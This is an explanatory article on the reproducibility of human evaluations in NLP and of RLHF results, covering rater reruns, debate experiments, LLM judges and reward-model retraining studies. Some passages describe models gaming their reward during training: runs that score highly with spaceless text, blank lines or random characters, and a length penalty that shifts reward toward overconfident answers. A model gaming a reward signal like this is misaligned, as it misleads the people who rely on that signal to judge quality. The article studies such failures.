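Here n is the number of studies, m is the average of their scores, and s* is the standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to understate it. For two studies, CV* is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average. If a system wins 60% of comparisons in one study and 54% in the next, the gap is 6 and the average is 57, so CV* is about 10.5. The scale must start at 0, so researchers first subtract 1 from ratings on a 1 to 5 scale.

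The project calls a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These bands reflect what reruns have typically produced, and nobody derived them from how much variation would matter to a reader. CV* also has some odd properties:

- In the example above, the losing system goes from 40% to 46%, which gives a CV* of 13.9 for the same change in the same votes.
- If a system wins 52% of comparisons in the original and 48% in the rerun, CV* is a "good" 8, although the winner has changed.
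- If one of two scores is 0, CV* is always 199.4. In one rerun of an error count, 0 errors became 13 for one system and 9 for another, and both got this value.

Two other measures ignore the size of the scores. Rank correlation compares the order of the systems, and is 1 if the order is identical and -1 if it is reversed. The simplest measure is the share of pairwise rankings that the rerun upholds. Four systems, for example, form six pairs, and a pair's ranking is upheld if the same system comes out ahead in both evaluations. Guessing would uphold half of the rankings on average, so 50% is a very bad result. For most readers, the share upheld is the measure that matters, since they want to know which system is better.

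### Six experiments from the 2025 report

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers eight reruns of six experiments. The paper by Bai and colleagues in this table is a 2021 study of summarization across languages and is unrelated to the Anthropic paper.

| Original study | What raters judged | Raters (original / reruns) | Average CV* | Rankings upheld |
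|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Informativeness of summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, twice |
| Yao and colleagues | Readability of questions and answers | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Overall quality of summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
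| August and colleagues | Factual errors in definitions | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Two reruns with new raters closely reproduced Hosking and Lapata's result. Raters saw a question and two paraphrases of it, and chose the paraphrase closer in meaning. On a scale from -100 to 100, the top system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both reruns, while the bottom system scored -39 in the original and -46 and -45 in the reruns. Both reruns ranked the four systems in the same order as the original. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of both reruns matching the original by luck is 1 in 576.

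This result also held despite several changes to the procedure. For one of the reruns, reported in *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) recruited raters on a different website, accepted raters from two more countries, paid about 45% more per hour and asked about only one of the original three qualities. The large differences between the systems made the result easier to reproduce. In their data, the best system won 78.5% of its 1,800 comparisons and the worst won 27.5%. The middle two won 50.7% and 43.3%, a gap closer to those that alignment papers often report, and their order held as well.

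Two reruns of the study by Yao and colleagues produced different scores but the same ranking. Raters scored question-and-answer pairs for children's stories from 1 to 5. The original averages were 4.95 for pairs written by people, 4.71 for the new system and 4.08 for an older one. In the 2025 rerun they were 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, because the new raters were harsher by 0.6 to 0.9 points. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports an earlier rerun by a different team, which got 4.71, 4.52 and 4.17, with a CV* of only 4.8. The reproducibility of the scores is therefore good or middling depending on the rerun. Average ratings from different papers can't be compared, even if both used the same 5-point scale, since the new system's 3.85 in the 2025 rerun is lower than the older system's 4.08 in the original.

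August and colleagues had two raters use the internet to check machine-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. When only errors found by both raters were counted, the three systems had error rates of 16%, 33% and 67%. In the rerun, the rates were 57%, 51% and 54%, so one of the three pairwise rankings held. When errors found by at least one rater were counted, the original rates were 38%, 52% and 86%, and the rerun rate was 78% for every system.

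Averaging the strict and lenient counts shows how often a typical rater rejected a definition. The original raters rejected about 27%, 43% and 77% of the three systems' definitions, but the new ones rejected about two-thirds of the definitions from each system. The new raters may have had a much stricter idea of an error, or they may have been unable to tell good definitions from bad ones. A study with two raters can't distinguish these explanations.

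The rerun of Reif and colleagues' experiment upheld 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings among six systems, which is worse than guessing. The system ranked first in the original, at 90 out of 100, came last in the rerun, at 46, which accounts for five of the nine failures. Six of the other ten rankings held. Some reshuffling was likely because five of the six systems had originally scored between 85 and 90. The laboratory also had to read the original scores off a bar chart by counting pixels, a method too imprecise to separate two of the systems. Chance would not easily explain a fall of 44 points, though, and the report gives no reason for it.

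Gu and colleagues compared two summarizers by their average rank, where 1 is best. Their new system averaged 1.38 and the older one 1.57. One rerun also favored the new system, 1.27 to 1.33, but the other favored the older one, 1.46 to 1.49. The raters judged at most 67 pairs of summaries, so the 0.03 difference in the second rerun amounts to about two comparisons. Together, the three studies are compatible with a small advantage for the new system or none. Yet by CV*, where lower means closer, the rerun that reversed the order is closer to the original (23) than the one that confirmed it (43).

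### When a rerun fails, and when two disagree

Across the partner laboratories' 22 reruns in the 2024 and 2025 reports, 116 of 154 pairwise rankings (75%) held, using the strict count for August and colleagues. Studies with many systems dominate this total, and the rankings within a study are not independent. Every ranking held in 11 of the 22 reruns. This half is close to psychology's replication rate, but the criteria are too different for a meaningful comparison.

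In several cases from the earlier rounds, the fault could lie with either the original or the rerun:

- Puduppully and Lapata had five sources of basketball reports judged by more than 200 people. Reports from a fill-in-the-blanks template came last for grammar, coherence and conciseness in the original and in one rerun. In the other rerun they came first for all three.
- For the fact-checking explanations of Atanasova and colleagues, one rerun upheld all three rankings and the other upheld one. Both laboratories also recalculated the published scores from the original raw responses, and their figures matched neither the paper nor each other.
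- Neither rerun of a test of synthetic speech by Lux and Vu confirmed its findings. When one laboratory swapped the labels of the two underlying speech systems, the correlation between its scores and the original's jumped from 0.00 to 0.99. Belz and Thomson think a mix-up of audio files likely, but could not establish what had happened.

If only one laboratory had repeated the basketball study, readers would have concluded either that the result was very reliable or that it was worthless, depending on which laboratory it was. This is a good argument for running every evaluation twice and for publishing the raw judgments so that others can check for swapped labels.

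### Which evaluations held up better

The 2025 report also brings together 26 evaluations from 18 papers across the three years. Nine had an average CV* below 11, twelve between 11 and 30, and five above 30. Belz and colleagues looked for features that were associated with better scores.

Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible, as sampling theory would suggest. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. The exception, a count of factual contradictions in the basketball reports, had a CV* of 85 despite more than 130 raters in each study. The original raters found very few contradictions (0.07 per sentence for the best source, against 1.5 in one rerun), and CV* becomes very large when scores are close to zero. When the same raters counted supported facts, which were common, CV* was 12.

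Fewer response options also seemed to improve reproducibility. Seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* below 11 gave raters three or fewer possible answers. Tasks that required more thought, such as checking facts or counting redundancies, tended to be less reproducible.

Relative judgments, in which raters compare systems, had an average CV* of 16.4, against 23.1 for direct ratings of one output at a time. This is weak evidence that the comparisons RLHF relies on are more reproducible, because a couple of very bad results pull up the average for direct ratings. The median was higher for relative judgments, at 20.5, than for direct ratings, at 18.2.

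These patterns are associations in a small, selected set of studies. Nobody assigned designs to studies at random, and design features often occur together. Crowdsourced studies, for example, tend to have many raters and a simple choice between two texts, so it is hard to say which of these helps. Some of the best results come from two papers by the same group with nearly the same design. The reports do not adjust for how much the systems really differed, which could matter more than any design feature. The set also includes only experiments whose authors cooperated, so human evaluations in general are probably less reproducible.

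### The detoxification study

One of the original studies, published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, is close to alignment research. It introduced DExperts, a method for stopping a language model from producing toxic text. At each word, DExperts adjusts the model's predictions toward those of an "expert" model and away from those of an "anti-expert". Raters compared its continuations of 120 prompts with those of plain GPT-2 and three other detoxification methods, DAPT, PPLM and GeDi. Three people judged each of the 960 pairs for toxicity, fluency and staying on topic.

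Two laboratories repeated the fluency judgments, one with 96 raters and the other with 90, and both reproduced the original results poorly by the project's measures. Belz and Thomson treated the most common answer for each pair of systems (DExperts, the alternative, or equally good) as the finding, and each rerun confirmed only two of the four findings. Across all the percentages, the correlation with the original was -0.36 for the first rerun and 0.07 for the second, while the reruns correlated with each other at 0.75.

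Most of this failure is due to ties. In the original, raters called the two texts equally fluent in 33–40% of cases, while in the first rerun they did so in only 19–23%. Removing the ties gives a different picture:

| DExperts compared with | Ties: original / first rerun / second rerun | DExperts' win rate without ties: original / first rerun / second rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% / 23% / 32% | 50% / 51% / 51% |
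| DAPT | 39% / 19% / 29% | 43% / 51% / 42% |
| PPLM | 33% / 19% / 28% | 54% / 59% / 54% |
| GeDi | 35% / 20% / 29% | 56% / 56% / 51% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that DExperts was as fluent as GPT-2, and both reruns support this. The clearest change between systems was in the first rerun, where DExperts matched DAPT after trailing it in the original study. The main difference overall was that the new raters were less willing to answer "equal".

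The toxicity result, which matters more, held up less well than the rerun's conclusion suggests. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) repeated all three judgments in *ReproHum #0927-3* and concluded that the evaluation "can be considered reproducible" because they saw no major differences. But the original claim was that raters found DExperts less toxic than every alternative more often than the reverse. In the rerun, this was true only against GPT-2 and PPLM. DExperts and GeDi were level at 20% each, and raters found DAPT less toxic than DExperts 25% of the time, compared with 17% for the reverse. Averaged over the four alternatives, DExperts' lead fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.5.

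None of the 26 evaluations tests a model trained with RLHF, so OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT with a second group of raters is closer to a rerun of an RLHF study than anything in these reports.

### Debate experiments as repeated tests

Human judges have taken part in several tests of debate, the scheme that Irving and Askell wanted to try out on people. All the tests described here used hard questions about long passages that the judges had not read in full.

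In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make judges more accurate. A follow-up by many of the same researchers added a round of counterarguments, which did not help either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges of debates between people were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single expert argue for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor any arguments.

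None of the later studies is a rerun of an earlier one, so two failures followed by two successes are not enough to conclude that the finding is shaky. The later studies changed who argued, how long the exchange lasted, what the judges could see of the passage, and the baseline that debate was compared with. The gains of 10 and 28 points don't measure the same quantity, because hearing one unreliable expert is a very different baseline from hearing nobody. Any of these changes, or a difference between the judges, could explain why debate helped in 2023 and not in 2022.

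Psychologists call this kind of study a conceptual replication, and it is good evidence when the results agree. Debate helped with both human and model debaters, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on one group's skill at arguing. No rerun could have shown that. When the results disagree, readers learn very little, because they can't tell a false finding from a true one that holds only under some conditions. A proper rerun would replace only the judges and keep the same questions, debate format and baseline. It would be fairly cheap if the judges only read finished transcripts.

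Some later work replaces the human judges with models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate this way on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat the single unreliable adviser throughout, but its advantage over answering the question directly varied by task. These results can help design experiments with people, but they don't show whether the results with human judges would replicate.

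### Model judges as a tiebreaker

When two reruns disagree, a third could help settle the question, but human raters are expensive. Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried model judges instead in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. They took three studies in which one rerun had agreed with the original and the other had not, including the studies of basketball reports and fact-checking explanations. They gave the original raters' instructions to eight open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters and combined the models into 12 panels.

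The panels mostly agreed with the original evaluation and the rerun that matched it. Their coherence scores for the basketball reports correlated with the original at 0.96 to 0.98, and with the dissenting rerun at about -0.6. The pattern was weaker for grammar. Huidrom and Belz suggest that the dissenting raters may have been an unusual sample, or that something went wrong in the analysis. A reversed sign in the code could produce a strong negative correlation, and scores attached to the wrong items could produce a correlation near zero. These explanations are guesses, but somebody with the files could check them.

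The third study, by Feng and colleagues, covered meeting summaries. Scores from all nine panels that judged the summaries correlated with the original scores at 0.89 or more, and with those from the dissenting rerun at about zero. But people wrote one of the seven sets of summaries, and that set scored far above the rest in the original and with every panel. Without that set, the panels' correlation with the original drops to between 0.2 and 0.6, while the agreeing human rerun still correlates with it at 0.88. The models therefore mainly confirmed that the human summaries were best. This counts against the dissenting rerun, which placed them third, but it provides little evidence about how the six machine systems should rank.

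The 2025 ReproNLP report applied the same check to its own disputed cases. For the scientific definitions, the models' ratings gave error rates of 25%, 35% and 85%, in the same order as the original. For the restyled sentences, they matched 10 of 15 rankings from the original and 9 of 15 from the rerun, a difference too small to favor either study. For Gu and colleagues' summarizers, they agreed with the original by 1.33 to 1.35, but that gap is even smaller than the one in the rerun that disagreed with the original, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either result.

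Huidrom and Belz argue that models may approximate the whole population's judgments better than a few raters do, because the models learned from text by so many people. This would explain the results, but so would a bias that the models share with one group of raters, such as a preference for fluent or detailed text. The 12 panels are also far from independent, because they draw on the same eight models, several of them from the same families, and developers usually tune chat models on the preferences of fairly small groups of raters.

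The objection carries less weight when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a definition is wrong, because a model that knows the subject can help show which raters were right. When the question is which of two answers people prefer, the study is measuring people's choices, and a model's agreement can't establish what those choices would be. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied substantially with the property judged, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. It recommends validating a model judge against human judgments before relying on it. When two reruns conflict, the human judgments needed to validate the model on that task are themselves in doubt, so a model judge is better used to decide which rerun's files to check first.

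## Retraining models to see whether reward model gains return

Researchers have to train the models again to find out whether the same training method would produce outputs as good a second time. New raters can only show whether people still prefer one set of existing outputs to another.

Papers often run together three claims about a reward model:

- It predicts human choices that it did not see in training better than an earlier reward model did.
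- Training a language model against it raises the scores it gives.
- People prefer the trained language model to the one that training started from.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, since training can find text that scores well without being good.

### An open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization result

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest public test of the training half in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' whole process and published their code, models and training logs. They used the human comparisons that OpenAI had released rather than collecting new ones. Their starting models came from Pythia, an open model family, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

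At each size, the team first trained the model to imitate 116,722 human-written summaries of Reddit posts. It then fitted a reward model to 92,858 comparisons. Finally, it trained the language model against the reward model for a million sampled summaries, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), OpenAI's reinforcement learning algorithm. The team ran all this with four random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at every stage, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate throughout, so careful tuning doesn't explain their results.

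| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Trained model, judged by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% ± 0.2 | about 40% | Two of four runs won under 20% against human summaries |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 72.6% | Beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion model |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 76.7% | Best run won nearly 80% against human summaries |

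The reproduction recovered the original pattern, in which larger models imitate better, make more accurate reward models, and win more often after training. But the judge was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and no people rated the summaries. The 80% can't be compared with the 61% that OpenAI's raters gave its 1.3-billion-parameter model, because both the model and the judge differ. GPT-3.5 may also be a lenient judge, since it agreed with the largest reward model more often than that reward model agreed with human raters. This could be because individual raters are noisy, but if GPT-3.5 shares the reward model's preferences, it will favor models trained to score well on that reward model.

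In the two failed runs at the smallest size, the second claim held but the third did not. Both runs earned a higher total reward than the successful runs, even after the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but their summaries ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A team that had trained one small model with one seed could easily have reported either that the method worked or that it ruined the model.

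### Details that decide whether training works

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, and several could change the result without anyone noticing:

- A model learns to stop writing from a special marker at the end of each training summary. Programmers often use the same marker to pad short examples to a standard length. The software then ignores it during training, and the model often fails to stop. Since length affects win rates, this convention can affect the headline result.
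- The reward model's output means something only at the end marker. At other positions it is almost always negative, so code that reads the wrong position trains the model on nonsense.
- A summary without an end marker gets a fixed score of -1, which pushes the model to finish within the length limit.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise the probabilities in the drift penalty change from one calculation to the next.

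The team also trained models with and without one method of rescaling rewards. Rescaling produced shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but the two versions did about equally well at matched lengths.

The original project was unusually well documented, but Huang and colleagues still had to fill in missing details. They made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had reused its Reddit posts to reach a million training summaries, and they inferred the -1 rule from an earlier project. A formula in the paper also didn't match OpenAI's code, and they could resolve this only because the code was public.

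Later papers have repeated parts of the result while testing other ideas. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used ordinary PPO as a baseline on the same Reddit task. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the imitation-trained model 70.4% of the time with Pythia and 68.4% with Llama 2. This is decent evidence that the training effect isn't limited to one team's code or one family of models.

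An attempt to summarize Icelandic court rulings went worse. According to *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the model first learned to earn reward with blank lines and random characters. Normalizing the rewards stabilized training, but the summaries still did not improve on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Raters might have seen an improvement that ROUGE missed. Because the language, task and preference data all differed from OpenAI's, this failure is better evidence about how widely the method works than about whether OpenAI's result was real.

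### Why a better benchmark score may not give a better model

Most teams don't have enough compute to train a language model against every candidate reward model, so they pick one by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that people or other checks have marked as better or worse. Whether that works depends on how they will use the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both main uses of reward models. Most items in the benchmark have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the simpler use, best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with how well the answers they picked scored on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

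In training, however, a higher benchmark score made little difference. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest scorers did noticeably worse because they had a different lineage, meaning that they started from a different version of the model, even when both versions descended from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model itself.

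Each reward model's reported result comes from the best checkpoint across several settings. This shows what a reward model can achieve, but not how often an ordinary run falls short. The nine tests also mostly measure skills rather than what people prefer.

### The size of the gaps between scores

One reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also uses the gaps between them. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. Both rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy and would select the same answer. But the simplest training algorithms raise an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, which is 0.5 in both cases. The best answer scores 0.4 above average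 with the first reward model and 0.02 above with the second, so training with the second raises its probability much less.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They define reward variance as the spread of the scores across answers that the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

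(reward variance)^(-1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum, other things being equal. The variance depends on both models. A reward model can separate one language model's answers clearly and give almost the same score to everything another one writes.

To test this, the team built a reward model with perfect accuracy but small gaps between its scores, and compared it with five ordinary ones that ranked between 59% and 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. The perfectly accurate one improved the language model more slowly. After one pass through the data, the true gain correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at -0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

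These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately designed to give a poor training signal, so their exact values mean little. The experiment measured true reward with another reward model, which also supplied the preference labels. High variance isn't enough either, because with longer training an inaccurate reward model stopped producing gains sooner, and the true reward could then fall. Still, the results, from three runs per setting, support the narrower point that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how fast training will help.

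### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger mismatch in *R-Align*, which studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately with each. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

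Lai and colleagues think the explanation lies in how reward models justify their choices. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty justification, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A reward model that correctly prefers a sympathetic reply, but does so because the reply has bullet points, will teach a language model to write bullet points.

Across the reward models the team tried, benchmark accuracy correlated with the trained models' results at only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also required a sound justification correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The higher correlation is impressive, but it comes from only a handful of reward models, including some the team had trained to give sound justifications. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference justifications and judged whether the reward models' justifications matched them. The measure needs to be tested on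 other teams' reward models.

A larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that some scoring errors don't matter. Training will make a bad answer less likely if it scores below the average of the language model's current answers, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better one. Other errors even help. A language model that often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones, and scoring those too low lets it improve again.

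Shang and colleagues therefore devised a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, three times each. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so using either measure to choose a reward model would often lead to a bad choice. A reward model again simulated the true quality, but the team found similar trends with a GPT model as the judge.

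Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, go back to human ratings. They collect no new ones, but use datasets in which several people rated the same item. If d measures how far selection by a reward score shifts the mix of answers, they approximate the gain in human ratings as

gain = A√d + Bd

A reflects how closely the score follows human ratings overall, and B reflects what happens as selection concentrates on high-scoring answers. If A is 1 and d is 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.22 when B is -1 and 0.37 when B is 0.5. So two reward models can have the same average correlation with human ratings and yield quite different gains.

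The formula predicted ratings of new items better than A alone, but only for weak selection, with d up to 0.1. Picking the better of two answers already shifts the mix by up to 0.19, and the two failed runs by Huang and colleagues drifted by about 50 and 85. When Choi and colleagues trained a real model with three seeds, the gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half the idealized prediction.

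### How much of the gain is length

Longer answers often win comparisons, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons learns to favor length. Training may then mostly teach a model to write more. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. As *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts, this reward reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gave over imitation training in chat models. If rewarding length alone produces most of the gain, a high win rate is weak evidence that the model learned what people value in an answer.

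The reproduction by Huang and colleagues provides some evidence that length accounts for only part of the gain. Their trained models wrote longer summaries than the imitation-trained models, and win rates rose with length. But when the team compared summaries of similar length, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with PPO still won more often at every length. Stiennon and colleagues had found much the same with human raters. Length could easily matter more in chat, though, because chat answers don't have the tight length limit that summaries do.

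Researchers have since tried to remove the effect during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard algorithm doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). A modified algorithm kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which another model judges the answers, from 77.2 to 92.8. A large gain is therefore possible with almost no extra length, though it may still come from other features that raise the judge's scores, such as confident wording or formatting.

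Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this worry is justified. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = reward - λ × (tokens/100)

With a length penalty of λ = 4 or 8, answers got shorter, as intended. But the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible. Each setting had four seeds, which makes a chance result unlikely. Once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training reinforced another feature that the reward model scored highly.

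A standard benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because it uses a fixed set of answers rather than those the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Corrections also often leave some of the targeted bias in place. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), even the least biased reward model in the comparison had scores with a 0.47 correlation with length.

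Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needs. Separating useful length from padding would require human judgments of answers that are similar in length but different in content.

### Variation between training runs

The usual error bar on a win rate accounts for variation in the raters and prompts sampled, but not for variation between training runs, because the study evaluates only one trained model.

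Chance differences between reward models begin in pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same data, combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for the later training on preferences. The models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. For the Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time.

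The reward models' scores diverged more as a language model was trained against one of them, because the language model moved toward text that this particular reward model happened to overrate. The human comparisons did not determine how to score this new text. Averaging several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it could not remove errors that all of them shared.

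Experiments on other kinds of training show that a single run can be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two reward objectives. On a measure of the models' behavior, one objective produced effects of +0.046, -0.070 and +0.110, and the other +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Every run was statistically significant by its own controls, including the one with the opposite sign, which alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that papers usually report.

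The problem is sometimes milder. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated three versions of a coding experiment with three seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion, and the versions ranked in the same order with every seed for the smaller models. Scores may vary less between seeds for larger models, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding of failures only in their smallest models. But code either passes its tests or doesn't, so a reward for code is harder to exploit than a reward model of human preferences.

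More raters can't fix this. Suppose that a method's true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a team compares two methods using one run and 2,000 judgments for each. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (3² + 1.12²)) = 4.5 points

where 1.12 is the sampling error for 2,000 judgments. With unlimited judgments it would still be 4.2. If the team instead trains each method four times and spends 500 judgments on each run, it falls to 2.6 points with the same number of judgments. The extra cost is in computing, and for a large model that cost may be prohibitive.

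### What a fair comparison has to repeat

A full repetition involves collecting new comparisons, training a new reward model, training a new language model and collecting new human judgments. Repeating only the human judgments tests the raters, while repeating only the two training stages tests the training. When a study compares two methods, both should get the same number of runs and the same tuning effort, or the one that gets more will tend to win.

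The main retraining studies repeated the middle stages and left out both human stages:

| Study | Reward models | Training runs per setting | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | New, four seeds per size | Four | GPT-3.5 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | New, 25 per task and size | Varied with the strength of the drift penalty | A larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| Razin and colleagues | New and existing | Three | A reward model |
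| Malik and colleagues | 17 compared | Best checkpoint over several settings | Mostly skill tests |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 existing | Three | A reward model, with a GPT judge as a check |
| Lamparth and colleagues | One existing | Four | Tests of factual knowledge |

The basic claim that RLHF can make people prefer a model's answers is nonetheless well supported, because the human evaluations and the training runs make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's raters preferred feedback-trained models in two separate projects, and a second group of raters agreed for InstructGPT. Other teams have since produced gains in the same direction with public code, different model families and several algorithms. The human evaluations and the open training runs would have to be wrong for different reasons for the effect to be an illusion. The margins were also large, and neither answer length nor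 the choice of random seed is likely to explain an 85% win rate.

The size of the gain is much less certain, and so is almost any claim that one version of RLHF beats another by a few points. Those claims depend on the seed, the match between the two models, the length of the answers, and the judge, which are the things that vary most.

Outsiders can't settle such questions for the laboratories' own models. Huang and colleagues could check the summarization result because OpenAI had released the comparisons, the code and a trained model, but for InstructGPT it released neither the prompts nor the individual judgments. An outside team can train a similar model on new data, but if its result differs, nobody can tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new data were worse.

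According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep updating the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models, which makes retraining even harder because a commercial model may have no single recipe to repeat. A laboratory can still retrain one stage with several random seeds, have new raters judge every run, and publish the spread of results. Readers could then see whether a reported gain is larger than the difference between two runs of the same program.

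## How many raters and items a finding needs

A team has to decide how many judgments to collect, from how many raters and about how many items. Psychologists settle this before a study starts by calculating its statistical power. The calculation for a win rate is simple if every judgment is independent, but each rater usually makes many judgments, so they aren't independent. The number of raters then matters more than most published error bars reflect.

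### Power for independent comparisons

Suppose that system A has a true win rate of p, and that every comparison comes from a different rater and concerns a different prompt. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from 50%, at the 5% level, a team needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 - p))) / (p - 0.5))²

comparisons. The 1.96 reflects the 5% level, and the 0.842 reflects the 80% power.

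| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 14 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

A win rate as high as InstructGPT's 85% can be detected with few comparisons, but each halving of the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes 783 comparisons at the 5% significance level, and a study of that size would still miss the effect one time in five. Raising the power to 90% increases the number to 1,047.

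Testing two methods against a common baseline takes more comparisons than testing them against each other. If one method beats last year's model 55% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, telling them apart takes about 1,565 comparisons for each method, or 3,130 in all. If raters compared the two methods directly, 783 would be enough.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialog systems. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30%. With 25 people, the smallest majority that reaches significance is 18, or 72%, so any study of that size that correctly detects the preference overstates it by at least 7 percentage points.

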